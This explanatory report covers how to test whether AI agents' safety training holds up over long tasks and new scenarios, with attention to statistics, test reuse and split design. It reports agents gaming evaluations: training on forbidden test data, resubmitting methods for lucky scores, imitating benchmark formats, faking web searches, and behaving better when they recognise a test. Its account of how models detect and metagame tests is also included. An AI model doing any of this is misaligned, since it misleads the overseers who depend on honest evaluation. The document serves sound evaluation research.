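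Counting steps can mislead too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. Sorting runs by their actual length will therefore put more runs in which something went wrong into the long group, so it is better to sort them by the task's designed length.

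### Exposure and decay

Suppose Tern has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule at each risky decision. Its chance of behaving well at one decision is 1 − *p*, where *p* = 0.005. If the decisions are independent, its chance of behaving well at all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

Pr(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This gives about 4.9% over 10 decisions and 63% over 200. Tern is as likely to commit a violation at the last decision as at the first, so the extra violations come entirely from exposure, the number of chances to go wrong. Decay, by contrast, is a rise in *p* itself, either as a task goes on or as tasks get longer.

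Independence means that the chance of a violation at each decision stays at 0.5% whatever happened earlier in the run. In an extreme case without independence, 0.5% of runs have a violation at every decision and the rest have none. The average rate per decision is still 0.5%, but the share of runs with a violation also stays at 0.5%, however long the task is.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result that does not assume independence. If the chance of a violation is at least *ε* at every risky decision, after any history without a violation, then the chance of at least one violation in *n* risky decisions is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The hard part in practice is showing that such a minimum exists, which an average violation rate of 0.5% does not do.

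The choice of denominator can change the apparent trend. In *SafeManip*, a 2026 benchmark of robot tasks, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on long ones. But the time robots spent in an unsafe state fell with task length when divided by the number of events that triggered a safety check, though not when divided by the length of the run.

### How to measure decay

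The simplest measure is the number of violations divided by the number of risky decisions. To see whether the rate changes during a task, the developer can calculate it at each position:

*h<sub>k</sub>* = *V<sub>k</sub>* / *N<sub>k</sub>*

*N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of runs that reach risky decision *k* without an earlier violation, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is the number of those runs that commit their first violation at that decision. Later violations need to be counted separately because the agent can see its earlier violation in its own record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents kept to their goal under pressure but often abandoned it when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it.

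Even this measure can mislead if tasks differ in risk. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk at each decision and half carry none. Over 200 decisions, *h<sub>k</sub>* falls from 0.5% to about 0.12% because the riskier runs drop out of the count, although no agent has become more careful.

Research on skill has met the same problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggests that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord later concluded that the rate declines during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proves that the usual success curves cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a declining rate, even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

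*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, but the late steps may have been harder than the early ones. Zhao avoided this problem by running identical steps inside tasks of two lengths. A Qwen model working through a chain of small sums got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 sums.

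In a follow-up experiment, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more answers. These results are about arithmetic, but they show that a longer task can change how an agent performs near the beginning. A safety test therefore has to vary task length and the position of the risky decision separately.

### What happens to safety in longer tasks?

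Shen and colleagues tested whether agents still follow a rule that the user gave much earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks it to carry on. Each of 103 scenarios has four versions, with a short or long history and with the rule either restated or not. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule:

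| | Rule restated | Rule only in the earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 did no worse with a long history as long as the user repeated the rule, so its failures seem to come from losing track of the instruction rather than from a general loss of caution. The four other large models also broke the rule most often in the bottom-right condition. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, which is short for a modern agent, so the experiment is little evidence of how agents behave at 200,000 tokens.

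In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules and asked for the same report after 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but always included a required incident number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements.

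The data support a narrower claim, that most of the decline comes from the rules about bullet points and code blocks. At turn 25, the same model still obeyed bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of runs. Gemma 4 showed almost no decline on any rule. Bullet points in a model's earlier replies could also make it more likely to use them again. Gamage acknowledges this possibility, and also that nobody has checked whether compliance with real safety rules declines at the same rate. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from their instructions levelled off over a conversation and shrank after reminders, so steady decline isn't inevitable.

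Sometimes the rule is no longer in the agent's context. When a record grows too long, the program around the model may replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes a rule that compaction deletes from one that remains but gets less attention. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the rules, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. An agent cannot follow a rule it no longer has, so a developer should check whether the rule was still in context before blaming the safety training.

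The easiest way to lengthen a task is to pad it with irrelevant text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests to agents with up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its original level according to the main text.

Neither change is clearly a change in safety, because both agents were also losing the ability to do the work. Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half and Grok's fell to zero. GPT-4.1-nano coped better when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens, and it did worst with descriptions of other tasks. The position of a harmful instruction can also matter, even when there is only one decision to make. *LongSafety* (2025) describes older models that obeyed a harmful instruction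 placed before a long document but responded safely when it came after.

One way to make a task longer is to allow more turns. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. In the category with the clearest increase, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. But the extra turns gave the simulated attacker more attempts. If the risk were the same in every turn, a rate of 62.9% over four turns would imply about 92% over ten. The increase is therefore no evidence that safe behaviour weakens over a longer run, although the rate would also be below 92% if some scenarios ended early or never went wrong.

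**Chains of separate tasks.** An agent with a memory can carry material from one task into the next. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the American energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Total violations rose over time, but they also rose for an agent without a memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

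To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents the same 20 requests after 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of routine notes. Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and software they tried. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (two requests) on one platform and 30% (six requests) on another. This is better evidence of decay than the mailbox totals, because the number of chances to go wrong stayed the same.

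### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

All these studies test existing models. Few studies seem to train an agent to be safe on short tasks and then measure its safety on longer ones. The closest result comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how far it extended beyond the lengths used in training. OpenAI also recommends that safety tests match the length of runs in deployment.

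Other training studies vary something besides length. Slutzky and colleagues held out tasks, and their safe teacher's runs averaged only about ten steps. Li and colleagues trained on single exchanges and tested on agentic scenarios, which changes the format and the tools as well as the length. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) trained agents over several generations in a simulated New York. It reports how many runs never failed and how long the others lasted before their first failure. Later generations did somewhat better on both measures, and the study also checked that they hadn't become safer just by moving less.

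Research on skill gives reasons to expect either result. *IterResearch* (2025) describes an agent that works well on runs far longer than those it was trained on, because its design keeps the amount of information it handles per step roughly constant. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on short stretches of work tended to stop too early, while those trained on long ones tended to continue too long. An agent that stops early faces fewer risky decisions, so it can look safer than it is.

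### Placing the same hazard early and late

To separate decay from these other effects, a developer can place the same hazard in tasks of different lengths. For the gap that Tern causes in the temperature log, the developer writes tasks of 15, 60 and 200 planned steps and puts the gap either at step 8 or seven steps before the end. The tools, the rule and the correct action stay the same. Every other step is harmless, so each run has one risky decision.

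The surrounding work should be one coherent job of fairly constant difficulty, with tools Tern already knows. The developer can also start each run from the same recorded history just before the gap, so that Tern's earlier mistakes don't affect the comparison. But an agent may treat a history differently if it did not produce it. A smaller set of complete runs would show whether this matters.

These invented figures are violation rates for an agent trained only on tasks of up to 15 steps:

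| Planned steps | Gap at step | Before safety training | After | After, with the rule restated just before the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 60 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 60 | 53 | 43% | 5% | 3% |
| 200 | 8 | 41% | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | 193 | 50% | 12% | 4% |

Safety training removed 95% of violations in the 15-step tasks (*G* = 0.95) and 76% at the end of the 200-step tasks, so the gain extends well beyond the training length but shrinks. Being in a long task makes little difference at step 8, so the loss comes mainly from what has accumulated by step 193. Restating the rule reverses most of the loss, which suggests that Tern had lost track of the rule. The reminder might also have alerted Tern that the rule was about to matter, so the developer should try restating it at harmless moments too.

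With 300 independent runs per cell, the 9-point difference between steps 8 and 193 in the 200-step tasks has a margin of error of about 4 points. The 3-point difference in the 60-step tasks could be due to chance.

The design deliberately leaves out exposure, the number of risky decisions an agent faces in a run, so the developer has to account for it separately for each deployment. Even if the violation rate stayed at 2% per decision and the decisions were independent, 64% of runs with 50 risky decisions would contain at least one violation.

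## Can a test stay held out after researchers and models have seen it?

If Tern does badly near the end of the 200-step tasks, its developer will probably change the training data and run the same test again. After ten rounds, the developer has used the test to choose the training data, even though that data contains no test cases. An automated system can run more than a hundred such rounds in two days. Later models may also encounter descriptions of the test in pretraining, or recognise it when they take it.

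### Choosing the best of many datasets

Suppose a developer tries 20 training datasets, and each leaves the agent with a true misbehaviour rate of 10%. With 100 test runs per dataset, the scores vary by chance, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 5% on average. If the developer reports only the lowest score, that dataset will seem to have halved the agent's misbehaviour. Another 100 runs of the agent trained on that dataset would give about 10%.

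The bias can be much larger when the developer uses each score to design the next attempt. If 100 rules label 100 transcripts safe or unsafe at random, the best rule will get about 62 right. If the developer instead keeps every rule that got more than half right, reverses every rule that got less than half right, and takes a majority vote, the vote will be right on about 79 of the same transcripts but only about half of any new ones. Developers do something similar when they test ingredients of a training mix separately and combine those that improved the score.

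The usual corrections for trying many options assume that researchers fixed the list of options before looking at the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a method for when they did not, which limits how much they learn from the held-out cases. Researchers query those cases through an algorithm called Thresholdout, for example to estimate how often an agent misbehaves. If the held-out and training cases give similar answers, the algorithm reports only that they are similar. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added.

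The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hold-out, provided that the number of answers revealing a difference between training and hold-out results grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats the limit on these answers as a drawback. A transfer test could reach that limit quickly, because its cases differ from the training cases by design. The developer would do better to compare two sets of cases from the test's own source, one open for development and the other accessible only through Thresholdout.

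Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that a developer can apply without special software. If the developer has received *k* bits of information from the test, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different agents that those results could have led to. If each of these agents has at most a probability *β* of getting a misleading score, the chance that the chosen one does is at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*β*. Combined with a standard bound for *n* independent cases, this gives a margin of

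*t* = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

where *δ* is the accepted chance of error. For 300 cases and *δ* = 0.01, the true misbehaviour rate could be up to 8.8 percentage points above the measured one if the developer has never used the test before. After ten results that say only "pass" or "fail", the margin is 13.9 points. After ten exact scores, which carry about eight bits each, it is 32 points. These are worst cases, and the real bias is usually much smaller, but they show why it helps to report less from each run.

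All these guarantees apply only to new cases from the same source as the hold-out. If the test contains three scenario families, the guarantees can't rule out that the developer chose training data that happens to suit only those three.

The main difficulty with the three honeypots of Kutasov and colleagues is that the researchers compared their datasets by average misbehaviour on these same tests. They call trying many dataset variants one of the most important parts of the work. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall from 22% to about 1%. With 100 runs each, the best of 20 datasets that all had a true rate of 22% would score about 14%. But the smaller differences between datasets could easily be due to chance, and more runs of the same honeypots wouldn't show whether the winning dataset suits these three scenarios especially well.

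Kutasov and colleagues describe the honeypots as held out, but the honeypots also served as a validation set. The advice model again did best on the broader automated assessment. That result is therefore stronger evidence, as long as the researchers did not also use the assessment's scores to choose the data.

### When AI agents do the searching

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much faster search. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see one another's results but not the test questions. Most searches tried between 150 and 220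 methods.

The score on each benchmark was the fraction by which training closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. This equals *G* when a perfect result means no misbehaviour. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking), averaged over the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases such figures upwards.

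They therefore checked the methods in other ways:

| Check | What was new | What limits its independence |
|---|---|---|
| A withheld benchmark for each failure | Another dataset, domain or task format, or unused scenarios from a familiar benchmark | The researchers chose it to test the same mechanism, then used it to pick the method they reported |
| Audits of one, three and five turns | Scenarios that an AI auditor invented | The auditor's instructions described the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, and one Claude model was both auditor and judge |
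| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The model, which in four cases came from another family | The withheld benchmark and the audits were the same, and the larger models went through the training too |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest optimised score also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. This result avoids the selection problem because nobody had used the withheld benchmark to rank those methods. For the remaining checks, Chen and colleagues selected whichever of the leading methods did best on the withheld benchmark. They say this made the benchmark a validation set and left the audit as the real test.

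The audit scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. In three-turn audits, the selected method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The selected methods scored safer than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and audit length. The auditor and the automated researchers were both Claude models. This is less of a problem because the rules forbade training on text from Claude or any other stronger model, so the small models had little opportunity to pick up a style that a Claude judge would favour.

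Chen and colleagues repeated the training on each larger model, so their results show that the method works on larger models but not that safe behaviour carries over from one model to another. The gains also held in audits of the larger models, so the evidence for them does not come from the withheld benchmark alone.

A single withheld benchmark can be a weak check. In one experiment, the agents optimised for only one prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. The same method closed 69.4% on the benchmark withheld in the main experiment, so someone who ran only that check would have concluded that the method generalised well.

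The audits also suggest that the last part of the search added little. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the selected method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the selected method 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they point out that the small models may have reached the limit of what training could achieve.

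In a later experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and chose among them by audit score. The best set closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimising for the audit score, another test would have to confirm the 65% result.

Agents can also deliberately exploit the reuse of a test. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its ranking.

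Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, found more direct violations when they asked agents to improve small models on a named test of skill within ten hours. The rules forbade training on test data, and the agents often acknowledged this. A judge still flagged 23 runs for contamination, including 12 of 84 by Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents loaded the test and trained on it. In a subtler case, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test items its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Human researchers do much the same when they read failed honeypot transcripts and then write training scenarios, usually without breaking any rule.

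### After a test is published

Once researchers publish a honeypot, its text can enter the pretraining data of later models, along with news articles, forum discussions and papers about it. Copies also spread through other datasets. Rank and colleagues found that an agent had trained on a public set of coding problems containing material derived from the test it was meant to avoid.

Exposure could raise or lower a safety score. OpenAI discusses the possibility of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model that has read many accounts of misbehaving AIs comes to expect such behaviour of itself. But a model that has read criticism of the blackmail test may have learned what it should do when an executive with a secret is about to replace it. Its score then improves, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to other temptations.

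Test designers have three common protections against this. One is to test only models whose pretraining ended before the test appeared. Another is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters placed in every test file. Developers can search their pretraining data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it has probably seen some of the files. The third is to keep the test private.

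| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date cut-off | The model reading about the test in pretraining | Exposure in later training, and training data written by people who know the test |
| Canary string | Accidental training on marked copies, if developers filter for the string | Copies without the string, paraphrases, translations and commentary |
| Private test | Outsiders training on the text | Repeated use by those who have access, and recognition by the model |

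Kutasov and colleagues relied on a date cut-off. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Pretraining for both ended before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario. The researchers' own training data still wasn't independent of the scenario, because they knew it well and modelled their synthetic honeypots on it. The cut-off also gives no protection for models pretrained after the tests were published.

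A test is harder to keep private if it runs on a commercial model, because the company that hosts the model receives every prompt. Even if the test stays secret, each score its owner reports to someone still training the agent reveals some information about it.

### When the model recognises a test

An agent that notices it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 40% of the time when it doesn't. If *a* is the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, then

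*r*<sub>test</sub> = (1 − *a*) × 40%

If safety training raised *a* from 20% to 80% and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 32% to 8%. *G* would then be 0.75, although the agent would still misbehave 40% of the time in situations it took to be real.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. For example, a 7% blackmail rate appeared when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested. Awareness also seems to have grown. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it might be being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from Claude Opus 4.6's system card about preliminary tests of that model by the testing organisation Apollo Research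 in early 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results were strong evidence.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the most detailed measurements in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from several kinds of test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as coming from a test or not. Other monitors checked the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

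| Source of the transcript | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

GPT-5.2 recognised private tests as tests almost as reliably as public ones, so it did not need to have read a test beforehand to recognise it. It seemed from its reasoning to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Keeping a test private therefore does little to stop a model from recognising it.

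The first column overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. The second column could understate it, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Williams and colleagues also found that reasoning about being tested seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the figures may differ for its successors.

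Test recognition is less of a concern for the automated researchers' results. When Chen and colleagues audited two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both scored near the minimum for evaluation awareness before training. The search also rejected any method that raised this score. But the score covers only what a model writes, and results from models that rarely notice tests are weak evidence about models that usually do.

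### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it hard for models to recognise. OpenAI's production deception test uses ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. The researchers select conversations in which models reliably deceive the user, delete the last response, and have the model under test write a new one. A second model then checks the tested model's reasoning for deception. Because the researchers chose the conversations for being difficult, the result does not measure how often deception occurs in ordinary use.

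Williams and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.3 million conversations from four periods of ChatGPT use between August 2025 and March 2026. They had a candidate model write the next response in each. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

The method can also be checked against what happens after release. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use. Over several releases, there were 13 comparisons in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half. Their method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, against 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking",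 in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

Another advantage of real conversations is that new ones arrive every day. A developer who has used last month's sample to choose training data can test on this month's. But the sample came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the same pool could supply training data. The developer has to keep the test conversations out of the training data, and ideally keep out other conversations from the same users too, because one person's requests often resemble one another.

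Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Models trained since WildChat was released may also have seen it in training.

These tests still omit much of real deployment. The main sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through their own software, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Each simulation also stops after one response, so it can't show how a user reacts or how a small mistake grows over many steps. And the conversations began with an older model, while a more capable one may attract different requests or come with new tools.

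Agents are the hardest case because their tools change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools for a study based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. With these resources, another GPT-5.4 model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones, picking the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time. Without them, the figure was 11.6%. A more capable agent might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

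Violations are also hard to measure when the temptation is rare. Suppose Tern causes a gap in the temperature log in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs and hides it in 2% of those cases. A random sample would contain about one violation per 500,000 runs, so even a large test might find none. The developer can plant gaps in real sessions to get more cases, but the agent may recognise an unexplained gap in an otherwise ordinary log as a sign that it is being tested.

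## Which split designs would make a transfer claim credible?

Suppose a developer wants to claim that safety training stops an agent from leaking confidential data in office tasks. The split has to fit the claim, so the developer first writes the claim precisely enough that a test could refute it:

> After safety training, the agent leaks confidential data in at most 10% of runs, averaged over families of office scenarios that were absent from training, even when it uses unfamiliar tools. It still completes at least 90% as many permitted sharing tasks as it did before the training.

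A leak here is any attempt to send confidential information to a person or system not entitled to it. Office tasks are tasks of up to 60 steps, done for one employer using email, chat, documents and spreadsheets. The threshold matters because no finite number of runs can show that an agent never leaks.

### Listing the factors and assigning the families

The developer then lists the factors on which cases can differ. For this claim, they include the kind of data, the recipient, the source of the pressure to share, tools, length, principle, generator and judge. The test needs new values for a factor if the claim extends beyond the values in training. This claim extends to new families and new tools. It covers lengths only up to 60 steps, so the test only has to cover that range. The same design can include the comparisons described earlier (crossed generators, reworded principles, and one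 hazard placed early and late) as extra tests.

Whole families then go to training, validation or testing. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has eight development families, which its developers used to debug their software and which never count towards a score. A useful rule requires every scored family to differ from the related development family in its entities, tools, numbers and solution structure, and a card for each task records how. In one development family, for example, the agent schedules three home services on one day, while in a related scored family it books a rail trip that involves a hotel and a disrupted connection.

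Before assigning families of scenarios to training or testing, the developer should group closely related scenarios together. An agent tempted to send a salary file to a journalist is in nearly the same situation as one tempted to send it to a competitor, so training on one scenario gives the agent practice for the other. *GRADE* (2026) measured this effect with a classifier of agent transcripts. On one collection of transcripts, the classifier's AUC was 0.590 when the researchers left only that collection out of training. It fell to 0.343, worse than guessing, when they also left out the related collections, though some of the fall may come from the smaller training set. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), detectors trained on four datasets about compliance with rules averaged only 0.552 on a different family of seven safety benchmarks.

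### Holding out one factor, then two

The developer can now test the agent with familiar and new families, each with familiar and new tools. The figures below are invented leak rates, with 60 families of 20 runs in each test:

| Scenario families | Tools | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training, with fresh instances | Familiar | 30% | 1% |
| New | Familiar | 31% | 2% |
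| From training, with fresh instances | New | 33% | 2% |
| New | New | 35% | 5% |
| New, by outside authors | New | 34% | 6% |

The transfer claim depends on the last two rows, where both factors are new, because an agent may cope with an unfamiliar plot or an unfamiliar tool alone but fail when it meets both. The second and third rows would help to locate a problem. Using the same new families in the second and fourth rows makes the comparison of tools more precise.

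Biologists use this kind of split for predictions about pairs of molecules. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs into three classes, according to whether both proteins, only one, or neither also occurs in training. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* uses similar classes and reports low scores for unfamiliar drugs, which it describes as realistic scores for drugs about which little is known.

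Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, go further and keep similar molecules together as well as identical ones. Their software looks for the split *π* with the least total similarity between cases in different sets:

*L*(*π*) = Σ sim(*x*, *x*′), summed over all pairs with *π*(*x*) ≠ *π*(*x*′)

Finding the best split is intractable in general (NP-hard), so the software first groups the molecules into clusters and then assigns each whole cluster to one side of the split. In a test on drugs and the proteins they bind to, prediction models did worst when both the drugs and the proteins were unlike those in training.

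The software discards any pair whose drug is in the training set and whose protein is in the test set. An agent developer should keep the equivalent cases, since they are the single-factor tests in the second and third rows. Joeres and colleagues also warn that their splits give overly pessimistic results if a model will be used on cases that resemble its training data. For example, an office agent that will only use one company's email system doesn't need a test with new tools.

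A graded version comes from research on language. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built questions about films from small parts, which they call atoms, and controlled how the atoms combine into compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then have to answer "Who produced Inception?" Every atom is familiar, but the combination is new. They measured the distance between training and test compounds as

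*D* = 1 − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>0.1</sup> *q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>0.9</sup>

where *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the weighted shares of compound *k* in training and in the test. *D* is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no compounds in common. The small exponent on *p<sub>k</sub>* means that what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all, rather than how often.

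Three kinds of neural network answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly after a random split, but only 15% to 19% when *D* was as large as possible. Accuracy fell steadily as *D* increased, and *D* predicted accuracy far better than question length did. These were small networks from 2019, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to modern agents, but the method is still useful because a series of splits shows where performance begins to fail. For the office agent, the atoms could be a salary file, the staff chat and a request from a colleague, and the test could combine them in ways that training did not.

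Keysers and colleagues also recommend tuning a model on a random split when the aim is to measure how well it performs on an unknown test distribution, so that tuning reveals nothing about the test. The validation families serve this purpose for the office agent.

### Why the number of families matters most

Runs from one family tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a plot and a temptation. Suppose a test has *K* families with *m* runs each, *n* = *Km* runs in total. Score each run 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and let *σ*² be the variance of one score. Assume that two runs from the same family have correlation *r* and that runs from different families are independent. The variance of the average score adds up *n* variances and the covariances of *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs within families:

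Var = [*nσ*² + *n*(*m* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = (*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With *n* independent runs, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. The expression in square brackets is therefore the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that this form requires groups of equal size.

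With five families of 200 runs each and a within-family correlation of *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,000 / 60.7 ≈ 16 independent runs. Adding more runs to each family would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by *r*, which is 5 / 0.3 ≈ 16.7.

A correlation of 0.3 means that differences between families account for 30% of the variance. For example, the agent might leak in 37% of runs in 27% of the families and never in the others. The developer can estimate *r* from the agent's behaviour before safety training, but five families give only a rough estimate.

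Dividing the same budget among more families makes a large difference. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the share of families in which the agent fails, if it fails in none of those tested:

| Families | Runs in each | Worth in independent runs (*r* = 0.3) | Upper bound on failing families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 16 | 45% |
| 20 | 50 | 64 | 14% |
| 59 | 17 | 173 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 3% |

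To derive the bound, let *θ* be the share of families in the whole pool in which the agent fails. If the developer draws *K* families at random, the chance that none of them is a failing one is (1 − *θ*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *θ* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*θ* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*K*</sup>

For *K* = 5, the bound is 45.1%. To lower it to 5%, *K* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 families.

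Like the earlier bound of 26% for ten clean families, this one assumes that the families are a random sample from the large pool the claim covers, and that testing always detects a failing family. The second assumption is less plausible with fewer runs per family. If the agent leaks in 2% of runs in a family, 17 runs would miss the problem about 71% of the time, but 200 runs would miss it only about 2% of the time. A developer worried about rare leaks therefore needs many families and many runs in each.

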